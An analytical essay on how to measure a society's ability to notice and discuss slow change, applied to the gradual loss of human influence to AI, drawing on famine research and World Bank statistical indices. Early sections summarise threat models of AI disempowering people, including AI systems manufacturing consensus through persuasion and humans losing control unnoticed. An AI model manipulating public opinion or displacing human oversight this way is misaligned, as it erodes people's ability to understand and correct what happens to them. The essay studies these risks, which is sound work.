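# Measuring a society's collective epistemic capacity

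## What the capacity is and what a measure of it must do

A society's collective epistemic capacity is its ability to detect changes in its own condition, report them, understand them and reason about them together. It is collective because no single member needs to hold all of it. For example, a country can know that its birth rate is falling although hardly any of its citizens has seen a birth register. No standard instrument measures the whole capacity, but governments, research institutes and campaign groups have built many that measure parts of it: official statistics, press freedom indices, expert ratings of political debate, surveys of what people know, tests of how well groups solve problems, and statistical methods for spotting slow change early. They built most of these for other purposes. A newer question is whether any of them could track a society's ability to notice and discuss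 a gradual loss of human influence to artificial intelligence.

When a town's water pipes begin to leach lead, somebody has to test the water (detection), and the result has to reach people who can act on it (reporting). Those people have to grasp that the pipes are the cause and that filters at the waterworks will not help (understanding). Then residents, doctors and councillors have to weigh the price of new pipes against other uses of the money and listen to each other's reasons. If any step fails, the steps after it fail too. The town will keep drinking contaminated water whether it lacks chemists to test the water or a newspaper to report the results, but the two failures need different remedies.

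Reasoning together is the hardest step to observe, because the reasoning behind an agreement is mostly not visible. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) warns that an AI system could produce consensus without people deliberating, or could manufacture it by persuasion. A poll in which 80% of residents back new pipes would not show whether they reached that view by reasoning together.

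### Epistemic security and epistemic risk

The nearest established idea is epistemic security, which *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines as a society's ability to reliably avert threats to the processes that produce, distribute and assess reliable information. The report draws on a series of workshops that used invented but plausible crises to explore what would slow a democracy's response. It lists threats including an attention economy that favours eye-catching content over truth, insular communities that reject unwelcome information, and technologies that make it harder to judge whether a source is trustworthy. *The greatest security threat of the post-truth age* (The Star, 2022), by a co-author of the report, concludes that a society might know exactly how to save itself and still fail because that knowledge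 cannot reach people.

Later users have stretched the term a little. Demos, a British think tank, applies it to a society's collective ability to "yield and deal in reliable and trustworthy information", which is close to a capacity. *Epistemic security*, a guide from the Global Forum for Media Development (GFMD), distinguishes epistemic security from information integrity (the quality of content) and from media freedom. Anyone choosing an instrument needs to keep the three separate. For example, reporters may be free to print anything they like and still have no way to find out whether a person or a program made a given decision.

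*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) reviews how AI could damage humanity's shared ability to form accurate beliefs, reason well and keep its sources of information healthy. It identifies three main mechanisms: persuasion and manipulation, cognitive offloading (handing mental work to a machine), and feedback loops in which people and AI systems draw on each other's output until the range of ideas narrows. Offloading mostly threatens the understanding step of the chain, persuasion threatens reasoning together, and feedback loops threaten detection and reporting, because a fact may never enter the loop if nobody outside it has gone and checked.

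Yang and colleagues think AI could also improve how societies form beliefs, though not by default. The essay *AI for epistemics* describes tools that could help by tracing where a claim came from and which evidence it rests on. It also suggests that most of the task may be getting people to want accuracy in the first place, which better tools would not obviously do.

### Gradual disempowerment

The loss of influence to AI means that human choices steer the economy, the state and culture less as AI systems take over the work and the decisions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest account of this process and the source of its other common name. Its argument starts from the question of why large social systems currently serve people as well as they do.

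Part of the answer is that people deliberately control the systems by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The larger part, on this account, is that the systems cannot run without people. Firms need workers, who then spend their wages. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US gross domestic product, and labour's share of it has stayed near 60% for over a century. States need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, any of whom may delay or refuse. Even a harmful ideology needs living people to carry it, which limits how much damage it can do to them. Kulveit and colleagues call this dependence on people implicit alignment, where "alignment" means the degree to which a system satisfies what people want.

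AI loosens the tie by offering a substitute for people's work. Firms that keep humans in charge of every decision lose ground to firms that don't, and states face the same pressure from rival states. A government funded by taxes on AI profits begins to resemble an oil state, which can neglect its citizens because it does not depend on their work. Society can drift gradually in this direction even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks. In the milder version, people stay prosperous or grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. In the severe version, they struggle to get basic necessities even as economic statistics show a boom.

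Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would not necessarily notice the shift and stop it, for reasons that affect every step of the chain. Detection suffers because growth and apparent prosperity could mask the shift, and because implicit alignment is hard to see when nobody has ever lived without it. People may come to get their news and analysis from AI systems, which would leave AI systems to report on AI. Administrative decisions may become too complex for humans to review, or the review may itself depend on more AI. Reasoning together may become harder too, because companies that gain from replacing people can spend the gains on shaping policy and public opinion, and states may acquire new means of influencing culture that make it harder for citizens to coordinate.

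Fixing one problem can also create another. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, citizens keep their purchasing power but become dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. This is why the paper warns that disempowerment "may subvert our traditional mechanisms for course-correction".

This paper makes an argument about incentives, with historical illustrations, but does not measure collective epistemic capacity. The two long economic series it cites show stability, which it predicts AI will end.

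### The objection that society is missing

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios extrapolate technical trends without specifying the social mechanisms. He defines a mechanism as a recurrent causal process through which people, institutions and shared meanings determine what a technology ends up doing. In the scenarios he examines, feedback only makes matters worse, and people remain passive.

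Real populations interpret what is happening to them and act on that interpretation. Depositors who wrongly believe that their bank is failing can make it fail. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike over AI, among other things, in 2023. Jedlička expects the European Union, China and the United States to follow different paths because they start from very different institutions, whereas Kulveit and colleagues write of a "global and permanent" outcome. He also thinks that expecting very advanced AI could cause a social rupture before the technology arrives, which he calls a social singularity.

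The charge that the feedback runs only one way is too strong. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest, regulation, checks and balances, and the cultural "antibodies" that societies slowly developed against spam and online radicalisation. They argue that such defences would weaken or come too late. But Jedlička is right that they say little about who would organise against the change, when, or with what success. He concedes, though, that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest interrupts them, and that some harms become clear only once they are deeply entrenched, as happened with fossil fuels.

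*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks at how individual people use language models, contains part of the missing mechanism at a small scale. If teams of humans and AI produce work that departs from what humans alone would have valued, but are cheaper or faster, they will win contracts and important work will gradually move away from human values. The mechanism is clear enough, but both assumptions need evidence.

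What divides the two camps, underneath, is whether people would notice. A weaver could see the loom that had taken his work. An applicant whose case a program decided may get the same letter as before, with the same official's signature at the bottom. Most of Jedlička's cases of resistance concern losses that people felt directly, in their wages or their trade, and the braking force he expects has to pass through detection, reporting and understanding before anyone marches. If a society's chain works for this less visible kind of loss, his objection is a strong one. If it doesn't, the passive society of the gradual scenarios is a fair description of people who have not been told. (Noticing is no guarantee of winning, either. The machine-breakers noticed, and their direct impact was often short-lived.)

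Jedlička's point about self-defeating predictions also creates a problem for measurement. If a warning prompts a timely correction, the record will show no loss, and the instrument that gave the warning will look as if it raised a false alarm.

### Which declines first

Papers also disagree about whether delegation to AI comes before or after the loss of human capacity. Sahoo (2026), *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, puts delegation first: institutions come to regard human deliberation as a slow and costly bottleneck, hand more decisions to AI, and so let human capacity waste away until people can no longer contest anything. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) suggests the reverse, that sustained AI use would erode cognitive and motivational capacities and, as a result, displace human participation. However,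 the finding in its title concerns individuals, and a society's capacity also depends on its institutions. Citizens could become worse at solving problems alone while their statistical office and courts carried on as before.

A decline could also have begun before either. Seger and colleagues' 2020 list of threats, drawn up before chatbots came into general use, already included attention-seeking media and closed communities. The list does not establish that the capacity had fallen, but it makes it risky to assume that the chain was working well before AI arrived.

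These accounts can all be partly true, since lost capacity makes delegation more tempting and delegation reduces capacity further. The order affects what a falling score means. If capacity falls before influence does, a falling score gives early warning. If capacity falls afterwards, the score confirms a loss that has already happened. If the two fall together, instruments that rely on alert journalists, experts and survey respondents get worse at the same pace as the capacity they are meant to measure.

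### Influence lost, awareness and capacity

Three quantities are easy to confuse: how much influence people have lost, how many of them know it, and how well the society can find out.

Influence is hard to measure even in principle. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people could keep formal authority while losing effective influence, as when a minister signs whatever an AI system drafts. The paper uses a scale from 0 (no meaningful human agency) to 1 (strong human influence) and acknowledges that any placement on it involves a value judgement about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. A single number also doesn't show how influence is divided among people. Kulveit and colleagues leave open the related question of how to tell AI that extends human abilities from AI that displaces human influence. A judge who writes twice as many rulings with an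 AI assistant might be an example of either.

Awareness is easier to measure, because a pollster can ask people about it. Capacity is harder, because it concerns what would happen if influence were to slip away. An invented example shows why awareness cannot stand in for capacity. Officers in a town's planning office sign every decision on building applications, but they may have come to approve whatever their software recommends. A pollster asks residents whether the software now decides in practice, and the table shows the share who would answer yes in each situation.

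| | Software decides in practice | Officers still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Town able to find out | 60% | 5% |
| Town unable to find out | 8% | 5% |

Suppose the pollster interviews 500 people and 6% answer yes. With a margin of error of about two points either way, that result fits three of the four cells. The town may be missing a real change, or there may be no change to notice, in which case its capacity could be excellent or dreadful. The capable town has a larger gap between its two columns, 55 points against 3, but the pollster sees only the column the town is in.

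High awareness can also be misleading. If 60% of residents blamed the software whether or not it was making decisions, they would be alarmed but unable to tell when it was. Capacity also doesn't guarantee influence. A town might fully understand that software runs its planning office but no longer have any way to change that.

Researchers can get around the difficulty in several ways. They can find a past change with a known date and see who noticed it, stage a change and see who notices, or inspect the parts of the chain one by one. For example, they can check whether the office records how often officers overrule the software, and whether a reporter is allowed to read that record.

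### The vocabulary of measurement

An indicator is something observable that stands for something nobody can observe directly. The share of residents who answer yes is an indicator, and so is the number of times officers overrule the software. A composite index combines several indicators into one score by a stated rule, often a weighted average. An average can be fairly high even when a society fails completely at one step. Suppose each of the four steps is scored from 0 to 1, and a society gets 0.9 for detection, reporting and understanding but 0 for reasoning together, because no news there ever leads to a discussion. Its unweighted average is still 0.675.

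Validity is the degree to which a score measures what its makers say it measures. A count of newspaper articles about planning software may not be a valid measure of public understanding, because it would also rise if the vendor hired a good press office. The usual way to check validity is to compare the score with ground truth, an independent record of what happened. In the planning office, that would be a trustworthy log of who decided what. Whole societies mostly lack such a record. Kulveit and colleagues note that many of the systems in question have no external reference points for judging how well they still serve people. They propose some measures for the economy, culture and politics, but those would need validating too.

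Detection lag is the time between the start of a change and a stated audience recognising it. The audience must be stated because the lag differs between audiences. If the software took over in 2020, an auditor realised in 2023 and most residents realised in 2027, the lag is three years for the auditor and seven for the residents. Drift makes the starting date uncertain, and people's sense of what is normal may shift with the change. Whether a lag is long or short depends on the time left to act. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes this point about armed forces, where subtle losses of control might go undetected until humans have already ceded their authority. Nobody has located the thresholds past which a loss becomes hard to undo, so nobody can yet say how long a lag would be too long.

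### Four tests for an instrument

Four tests can show whether a particular instrument has these problems. An instrument passes the first, coverage, if anything that goes into its score concerns AI's influence. Many good instruments fail because they were designed before AI's influence became a question, and even perfect data on newspaper closures or internet access does not make up for that.

A measure is sensitive if its score would move when influence shifted. A measure can cover AI and still lack sensitivity. If the pollster had asked whether officers make the final decision, residents of every town in the table could truthfully have answered yes, because officers sign the letters.

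A measure is timely if its score would move soon enough for somebody to act. The delay includes the time a change takes to show up in the indicator and the time needed to collect, check and publish the data.

An instrument is independent if it would still work when AI supplied the information or the judgement behind it. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes how the primary sources that people and machines both use as ground truth could become contaminated as AI systems report news and other AI systems take it in and spread it. *Sociopolitical risks of AI* warns that journalists, policymakers and citizens who consult the same AI systems may converge on the systems' default answers and stop judging independently.

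An expert panel could lose much of its precision this way. If n raters are equally accurate and the errors of any two have correlation r, the panel's average is only as precise as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent raters. Ten raters with unrelated errors therefore count as ten, but if they all lean on the same assistant and their errors correlate at 0.8, they count as about 1.2. Their ratings would also agree more closely than before, so anyone who took agreement as a sign of quality would conclude that the panel had improved.

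## Famine and the press: evidence that open information helps governments notice

Famines are a good test of whether open information helps a society respond to trouble, because they have occurred under many kinds of government and leave traces in death registers and grain prices that researchers can check decades later. In the best-known study of this record, the economist Amartya Sen's *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999) concludes that no independent democracy with a reasonably free press has ever had a major famine. Sen's *Insurance Against Famine* (1998) lists famines in other societies, from ancient kingdoms and colonies to one-party states.

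Sen's claim rests on his view that people starve in a famine because they can no longer obtain food, which can happen even when there is plenty nearby. Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, recounts Sen's main example, Bengal in 1943. The province had considerably more food than in 1941, when there was no famine, but prices had risen beyond what rural labourers could afford, and three million people died. A government can therefore prevent most famine deaths fairly cheaply, for instance by paying the destitute to work on roads so that they can buy food, but only if it knows that people are going hungry and wants to act.

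A free press helps governments notice a famine and gives them a reason to act. Reporters in a drought-stricken district can tell ministers what their own officials don't know or would rather not pass on. They also inform voters and the opposition, so a minister who does nothing may lose votes at the next election. These two mechanisms are separate, and a government could have either without the other. Only the first concerns detection in the strict sense, because electoral pressure works even on a minister who is already fully informed.

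### China and India

Sen's central comparison is between China in 1958–61 and India after independence. China's economy was in many ways more successful, yet by his estimate nearly 30 million people died there while the government kept disastrous policies in place for three years. Those policies faced no challenge from opposition parties, newspapers or contested elections. India had its last great famine in 1943, four years before independence, and on Sen's account famines then stopped abruptly, although droughts continued.

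The two countries differed in more than their newspapers. China had banned private trade in grain and stopped peasants from leaving their villages, so hungry people could not buy food or leave to look for it. Comparing India with its own past removes some of these differences. *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (Besley and Burgess, 2002) describes the Famine Codes that British administrators drew up after 1880. The codes told local officials to watch for falling harvests and rising food prices, and to respond with public works and relief centres. Despite this early-warning system, colonial India still had major famines in 1896–97, 1899–1900 and 1943. Independent India kept the approach and added elections. This suggests that the colonial system had lacked pressure on the government to act, although much else changed in 1947 too.

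Later work on China gives more evidence about the role of information. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, calculate that the countryside as a whole had enough to eat. After the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, rural people were left with an average of about 2,300 calories per person per day. The researchers estimate that a person needed about 800 to stay alive, and about 1,900 for heavy labour and healthy child development. Since people starved anyway, some must have had far less than the average. Surprisingly, death rates were higher in the provinces that grew more food per person, a pattern that appeared only in the famine years.

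Their explanation is that the state used past harvests to fix in advance how much grain it would take from each place. They illustrate it with two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tons to survive. Region A grows 250 tons in a normal year and 200 in a bad one, while region B grows 170 and 136. One year in five is bad. The government sets quotas that would feed everyone equally if the harvest were average, then collects them whatever the actual harvest.

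| Tons of food (rounded) | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 240 | 163 | 0 |
| Quota taken (−) or received (+) | −106 | −29 | +134 |
| Harvest in a bad year | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Food left in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |

Region A starves although it has the best farmland in the country. If the government had counted the harvest before collecting it, it could have shared 336 tons equally, giving each region 112 tons.

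China's government could not measure harvests quickly. Verifying one often took more than a year, so in practice the quotas were based on harvests at least two years old. Political purges in 1957 had also removed many of the statisticians. Local officials under-reported harvests to keep grain back, or over-reported them to win promotion. Rigid quotas that ignored these reports were meant to give officials less reason to do either. Meng and colleagues estimate that the quota system accounts for 32–43% of the famine's deaths, which leaves more than half to other causes.

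A free press might have supplied faster and more independent reports from the villages, but some news of the famine did reach China's leaders. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, warned other leaders of the danger of famine at Lushan in July 1959. Many of them did not believe him, or blamed any shortage on lax enforcement of collective farming. The systematic response began only in the summer of 1960, when a large share of the victims were already dead. Myhrvold-Hanssen therefore goes too far in writing that China's political elite was unaware of the famine. Mao later remarked that "without democracy you have no understanding of what is happening down below", which is a fair description of the problem, though it somewhat plays down his own part in it. In a country with a free press, many other people would have given the same warning as Peng, and leaders would have found it harder to dismiss.

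### Newspapers and relief in Indian states

Besley and Burgess put Sen's idea to a statistical test within one democracy. They collected yearly data on India's 16 main states from 1958 to 1992 and asked whether state governments reacted more strongly to trouble where more people read newspapers. They measured the reaction in two ways: the grain that a state handed out through its public distribution system, and its spending on disaster relief. Falls in the grain harvest turned out to drive the first, and flood damage to crops the second. The equation they estimated has this form:

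relief = state effect + year effect + δ × shock + φ × circulation + γ × (shock × circulation) + other factors + error

The state effect absorbs anything about a state that stays constant, such as its geography, and the year effect absorbs anything that happens to all states at once. The coefficient φ shows whether states with more newspapers give more relief in general. The more important coefficient, γ, shows whether newspapers change the response to a given shock.

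Both interactions are statistically significant. In a state with 50 newspaper copies per 1,000 people, the estimates imply that when the harvest falls by 20 kg per person, public grain distribution rises by less than 0.1 kg per person. With 150 copies per 1,000 people, about the average for Kerala, the rise is nearly 1 kg, which still replaces only about a twentieth of the lost harvest. For floods, each rupee of crop damage is associated with about 15 paise of relief at the lower circulation and 31 at the higher one. Besley and Burgess calculate that a 10% fall in food production is associated with a 1% rise in public food distribution at the median circulation and a 2.28% rise at the 75th percentile.

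One often-quoted result from the study looks wrong. According to the text, a 1% rise in circulation is associated with 2.4% more public food and 5.5% more disaster relief, but the paper's own coefficients and averages imply about 0.26% and 0.69%. The printed numbers would be roughly right for a 10% rise.

Two checks help test whether newspapers cause relief. The first replaces the actual harvest with the part that extreme rainfall predicts, to rule out that harvests and relief share some political cause. The interaction barely changes. The second splits circulation by language. Papers in regional languages account for the result, while English and Hindi papers show no significant effect. This fits the theory, because regional papers cover local floods and local people can read them.

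The controls include income and urbanisation but not literacy, which could confound the result. People who learn to read Malayalam will buy more Malayalam newspapers, and they may also be better at demanding help in other ways. The language test is also weaker than it looks, because most newspapers in states such as Bihar and Madhya Pradesh were in Hindi, so Hindi papers were the local press there and still showed no clear effect.

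Besley and Burgess's last check uses newspaper ownership. Party-owned papers tend to sell fewer copies, perhaps because readers trust them less, so ownership can be used to isolate changes in circulation unrelated to a state's need for relief. The interactions remain in this check. However, ownership predicts circulation rather weakly. The F statistic, which measures the strength of that link, is 5.7 to 5.9, and econometricians usually want at least 10. Party ownership may also directly affect how a state is run. I think the study makes a causal effect likely but does not settle its size.

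The study is also better evidence that newspapers put pressure on governments than that they inform them. In its model, politicians already know who needs help, and voters learn from newspapers whether the politician made an effort. In line with this, states with higher turnout and closer party competition also responded more strongly to shocks. The data don't show that newspapers helped ministers find out about floods sooner, and the study measures relief, not lives saved.

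### Famines in democracies

Bihar, a poor state in northern India, had a severe drought in 1966–67, and India has a reputation for handling it successfully. Myhrvold-Hanssen argues that Bihar had a famine by Sen's own criteria. The state's death rate reached 13.9 per 1,000 people in 1967, against a normal rate of about 10. One survey found that daily intake fell from 2,200 calories a head to nearly 1,200, although another put intake in the worst areas at about 1,450. Labourers in those areas ate 1,210 calories a day, while farmers who worked their own land ate 1,840. Sen regards this kind of gap between groups as typical of famine.

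India had a free press at the time, and it covered the crisis. Myhrvold-Hanssen cites the political scientist Paul Brass, who found that newspapers turned the crisis into a political drama and accepted the official explanation of drought and crop failure, although official statistics suggested other causes. Myhrvold-Hanssen concludes that food prices may be a better warning than newspapers. In August 1967 rice cost 288 rupees per quintal (100 kg) in Bihar and less than 90 in Punjab, because the government restricted the grain trade between states.

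Sen's claim is about substantial famines, so a defender can reply that Bihar was a partial failure on a much smaller scale than China's. The World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark*, which compares famines with a rating of freedom of expression, reports a different reply from the political scientists Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer. They argue that the Indian government did little about a well-publicised problem because the people affected were few and had little political influence. This is consistent with the idea that democracies respond to pressure, but it implies that publicity is not enough to make them act.

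Sudan had competitive elections and a free press in 1986–89, but it also had a terrible famine in the south, whose people had few seats in the assembly and little newspaper coverage. The World Peace Foundation describes a similar failure in north-eastern Nigeria, where marginalised groups waited too long for help and thousands died. It notes that 17 of the 22 famines it considers occurred during conflicts, when ordinary government breaks down.

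Malawi's famine of 2002 is harder to reconcile with Sen's account. Rubin (2008), in *The Malawi 2002 Famine*, finds that the country had plural institutions, a free press and a government that paid close attention to food. He blames a weak government's worsening relations with the foreign donors it depended on heavily. Detection and reporting seem to have worked, but the government lacked the means to respond. In *The Niger Famine*, Rubin also classes Niger's food crisis of 2005 as a famine. It happened because the goods poor people sold bought less food than before, rather than because the harvest collapsed. This supports Sen's account of why people starve, but it counts against his claim that democracies prevent famine, since Niger was an electoral democracy.

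A common defence is that such countries were not yet real democracies. Brookings' *Democratic governance is critical to averting famines in Africa* argues that most African states are still consolidating their democracies. This may be correct, but if a famine is itself a reason to reclassify a country as an unconsolidated democracy, no famine could ever count against the theory.

The solution is to define a free press without looking at the outcome. Crooked Timber's *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005) tries this with Zimbabwe, where the authorities harassed journalists and censorship was widespread. The post still counts the press as free in the sense that matters for Sen, because newspapers would have printed news of a famine. This standard is narrower than the one most press freedom scores apply, and more useful for measuring detection. A country's newspapers might meet it for famine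 but not for other subjects.

Taken together, these cases make Sen's universal claim too strong. The weaker claim, that open information and elections make a large, neglected famine much less likely, survives them. (Statistical comparisons across countries are few, and they disagree.)

### Chronic hunger and other slow news

Sen's claim about the protection a free press offers does not extend to ordinary undernourishment. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and the economist Jean Drèze argued that India's newspapers were good at exposing a looming famine but bad at dealing with chronic hunger. Drèze and Sen compared ordinary death rates in the 1980s, which were about 12 per 1,000 people in India and 7 in China. In India's population of 781 million, the difference came to 3.9 million extra deaths a year. Every eight years or so, India lost more people to its higher normal death rate than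 China had lost in its entire famine. Not all of these people died of hunger, but the death toll was large enough to be major news.

Besley and Burgess report the same contrast in public spending, though only in a footnote. Food distribution and disaster relief rose with harvest failures and floods, but once they controlled for state and year effects, neither was related to how many people in a state were poor. About half the population was below the poverty line over the period.

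Part of the reason is that news requires a new event, and a district where half the children are underfed this year, as they were last year, doesn't provide one. A minister who ignores a famine also fails visibly and at a particular time, whereas responsibility for chronic hunger is spread over decades of governments. Remedies for chronic hunger are also slower and more contested than handing out grain. N. Ram, an Indian newspaper editor whom Myhrvold-Hanssen quotes, thought that his country's press was increasingly trying to cover poverty, but that its coverage could look "tame" and was frequently incompetent.

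Open discussion can still help solve slow problems. Sen credits it with helping to lower birth rates in Kerala, where fertility fell to 1.7 children per woman without coercion as people came to see small families as the modern choice. Kerala's population, especially its women, was also unusually literate. To deal with gradual problems, free societies seem to need readers who can follow an argument for years and people willing to keep making it.

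Even sudden disasters can get less coverage when there is other big news. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, studied about 5,000 natural disasters around the world between 1968 and 2002. They measured how crowded the American television news was each day by the airtime given to the top three stories. The United States was less likely to send relief when a disaster coincided with other big news, including the Olympic Games. Since the Olympics don't affect how severe a disaster is, they conclude that competing news reduced coverage of the disaster, which in turn reduced relief. This is a cleaner design than the Indian one because the timing of the Olympics is unrelated to how much help other countries need. Again, the result mostly shows that coverage puts pressure on governments, not that it informs them, since American officials had other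 ways of learning about a large earthquake.

Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that a food shortage had to kill nearly 40,000 times as many people as a volcano to have the same chance of appearing on the news. Food shortages build up over months, without the sudden spectacle of an eruption.

A gradual loss of human influence to AI would be more like the food shortage, and in some ways harder to notice. Hungry people at least know they are hungry, and a doctor can weigh them. Lost influence also has no equivalent of the price of rice in Bihar, which changes automatically when things go wrong. A dramatic AI accident would probably get plenty of coverage, but it could crowd out news of the gradual loss as easily as the Olympics crowded out a flood. Pressure on governments would also weaken if they came to depend less on the people applying it, as Kulveit and colleagues expect.

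Some slow changes make the news regularly. A rise in unemployment of a tenth of a percentage point can lead the evening bulletin because a statistical office publishes the figure on a fixed day each month, which gives reporters an event to cover.

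## How well a state can count its own society

Producing a monthly unemployment figure requires someone to interview tens of thousands of households, sort their answers by fixed rules and publish the result whether or not the government likes it. Few slow changes are measured this way, and poor statistics can hide very large ones. When Ghana updated its method for calculating gross domestic product (GDP), its economy turned out to be 60% bigger than the old figures showed, which moved the country from low-income to middle-income status. A similar revision raised Nigeria's GDP estimate by 89%. Dang, Pullinger and colleagues (2023) cite both cases in *Statistical performance indicators and index*, which presents the World Bank's official tool for measuring how well countries produce statistics.

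### The Statistical Performance Indicators

The tool, known as the SPI, gives each country a score from 0 to 100. Its framework has five pillars divided into 22 dimensions, but the World Bank can score only some of the dimensions.

| Pillar | Dimensions in the score | What earns points |
|---|---|---|
| Data use | 1 of 5 | Figures on poverty, child deaths, debt, drinking water and work that international bodies can use |
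| Data services | 3 of 4 | International Monetary Fund publication standards, open formats online, a catalogue of survey data |
| Data products | 4 of 4 | Recent values for the indicators of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals |
| Data sources | 3 of 4 | Recent censuses and surveys, registration of births and deaths, figures for regions and districts |
| Data infrastructure | 1 of 5 | Ten technical standards, for example for national accounts and consumer prices |

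According to the World Bank's *Statistical Performance Indicators (SPI)*, 14 dimensions have usable methods and sources, which supply 51 indicators, and eight others have none. The score uses only 12 of the 14 because the dimensions on statistical law and funding cover too few countries.

The World Bank's *Technical Documentation of SPI Indicators* lists data use by parliaments, ministries, civil society and academics among the dimensions that have no established method of measurement. The "data use" pillar therefore makes up a fifth of the score but does not show whether anyone in the country uses the figures. A state could get full marks for excellent statistics even if no journalist or member of parliament used them.

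Most indicators have simple scoring rules. A population census in the past ten years earns 1 point, and one in the past twenty earns 0.5. Three labour force surveys in ten years earn 1 point, two earn 0.67 and one earns 0.33. For the development goals, a figure that an international agency had to model for lack of national data earns nothing. The scores then go through three rounds of averaging:

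dimension = average of its indicators

pillar = weighted average of its dimensions

overall score = (sum of the five pillars) / 5

Most pillars weight their dimensions equally. The data sources pillar, for example, gives a quarter of the weight each to censuses, surveys, administrative records and geographical data. The data products pillar instead weights each dimension by the number of development goals in it.

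Somalia scored 19.6 in 2019, the lowest in sub-Saharan Africa, according to the World Bank's *Measuring the Statistical Performance of Countries*. It got 0 for data sources and 0 for data infrastructure, so its other three pillars must have added up to 98 out of a possible 300:

(98 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 19.6

Suppose Somalia had then held a population census. That is one of three kinds of census, censuses are a quarter of their pillar, and the pillar is a fifth of the total. The direct gain would have been 100 × 1/3 × 1/4 × 1/5, or about 1.7 points, for a score of 21.3. (Census results might also have helped with some of the development goals.)

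The same arithmetic gives oddly large weight to a standardised online catalogue of survey data, because it is the only indicator in its dimension, which is one of three under data services. A country that sets one up gains 100 × 1/3 × 1/5, or 6.7 points, four times what it gains directly from counting its population. When the World Bank recalculated every score with one indicator removed at a time, removing this one made the biggest difference. The Bank advises readers to compare broad groups of countries and ignore small gaps, which seems right.

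### Before and after the SPI

The SPI replaced the Statistical Capacity Indicator, which the World Bank published from 2004 to 2020. According to Our World in Data's *statistical capacity indicator*, the older score covered 25 criteria in three areas (availability, collection and practice) and was the simple average of the three. It left out most rich countries and had no indicators for labour force or business surveys. It could also change sharply from one year to the next. Dang and colleagues note that the scores of Cameroon and Sudan rose by around 24% between 2015 and 2016, although statistical systems usually improve slowly. The old and new scores have a correlation of 0.765, so the switch could noticeably change a country's standing.

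The World Bank's *New Statistical Performance Indicators (SPI) data release* (2025) added the latest results, which cover 188 economies in 2024, in November 2025. The copy of the series in Our World in Data's *Statistical performance indicators (SPI)* (2026) had no later results as of July 2026. Average scores rose steadily from 2016 to 2021 and have been flat since. Data services have improved by 25% since 2016 but data sources by only 3%, so countries have improved much more at putting figures online than at collecting them. The World Bank reports that some lower-income economies improved in 2024 and are closing the gap, while richer ones slipped. Over the whole period, though, high-income countries gained more than low-income countries (12 points compared with 10).

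Open Data Watch, a non-profit organisation, publishes a rival measure, the Open Data Inventory. Its assessors look at what a visitor can find on official websites. According to a note from the Palestinian statistical office, PCBS, the coverage half of the inventory spans 22 categories of social, economic and environmental statistics and records whether figures exist for each, how recent they are and whether they go down to regional level. The openness half is based on whether a computer can read the files, whether they need proprietary software, how users can download them, whether definitions come with them and whether the licence allows reuse.

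The inventory is closer to the reporting step than most of the SPI, since it covers what an outsider can obtain. The two scores have a correlation of 0.84, but this is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent. The SPI takes its openness and regional-data scores, about 12% of its total, from the inventory. Neither measure tests whether published numbers are true.

### Checking the numbers themselves

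The SPI contains one partial check on accuracy. A country earns credit if its reported labour force participation is within ten percentage points of the International Labour Organization's estimate. That margin is wide, and the check is partly circular because the estimates draw on the figures that countries report.

Other measures look for signs of error in the data a state produces. *A composite metric for assessing data on mortality and causes of death* does this for death records. It compares the number of registered deaths with the number expected, and counts deaths recorded with a useless cause, with no age or sex, or with a medically impossible diagnosis, such as a man dying in childbirth. An office with a modern law and a good website would still score badly if its records contained many such errors.

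People who don't know their exact age tend to give a round number, so a census may record far more people aged 40 than 39 or 41. Demographers call this age heaping. Melissa Lee and Nan Zhang (2017) use it in *Legibility and the Informational Foundations of State Capacity* to measure legibility, or how much a state knows about its citizens and their activities. Where the state registers births, issues identity papers and enrols children in school by age, people have reason to know their age and documents to prove it, so heaping suggests that the state has had little contact with the people counted.

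Lee and Zhang measure heaping with the Myers index, which compares how many people report ages ending in each digit. A plain count would mislead, because there are usually more people aged 40 than 49 even when everyone reports correctly. The index corrects for this by counting twice, once from age 10 and once from age 20, and blending the counts for each final digit d:

blended count = (d + 1) × (count from age 10) + (9 − d) × (count from age 20)

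With accurate ages, each final digit should have about 10% of the blended total. The index is half the sum of the ten absolute deviations from 10%. In a hypothetical census, 22% of the blended total falls on ages ending in 0, 16% on ages ending in 5, and 7.75% on each of the other eight digits. The deviations are 12, 6, and 2.25 for each of the other eight digits, which add up to 36, so the index is 18. This means, roughly, that 18% of people would have to change their answer to spread the final digits evenly. The index runs from 0 to 90, which it would reach if every age ended in the same digit.

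The measure is cheap, and few governments would think to fake it by smoothing the last digits of their citizens' ages. But economic historians use the same heaping to measure numeracy, and it is hard to tell from a single census whether people struggle with numbers or the state keeps no records. Custom also affects heaping. Chinese censuses show little of it even among people with little schooling, because people remember the zodiac animal of their birth year. The index is also not useful for rich countries, where nearly everyone has a birth certificate and the score is close to zero.

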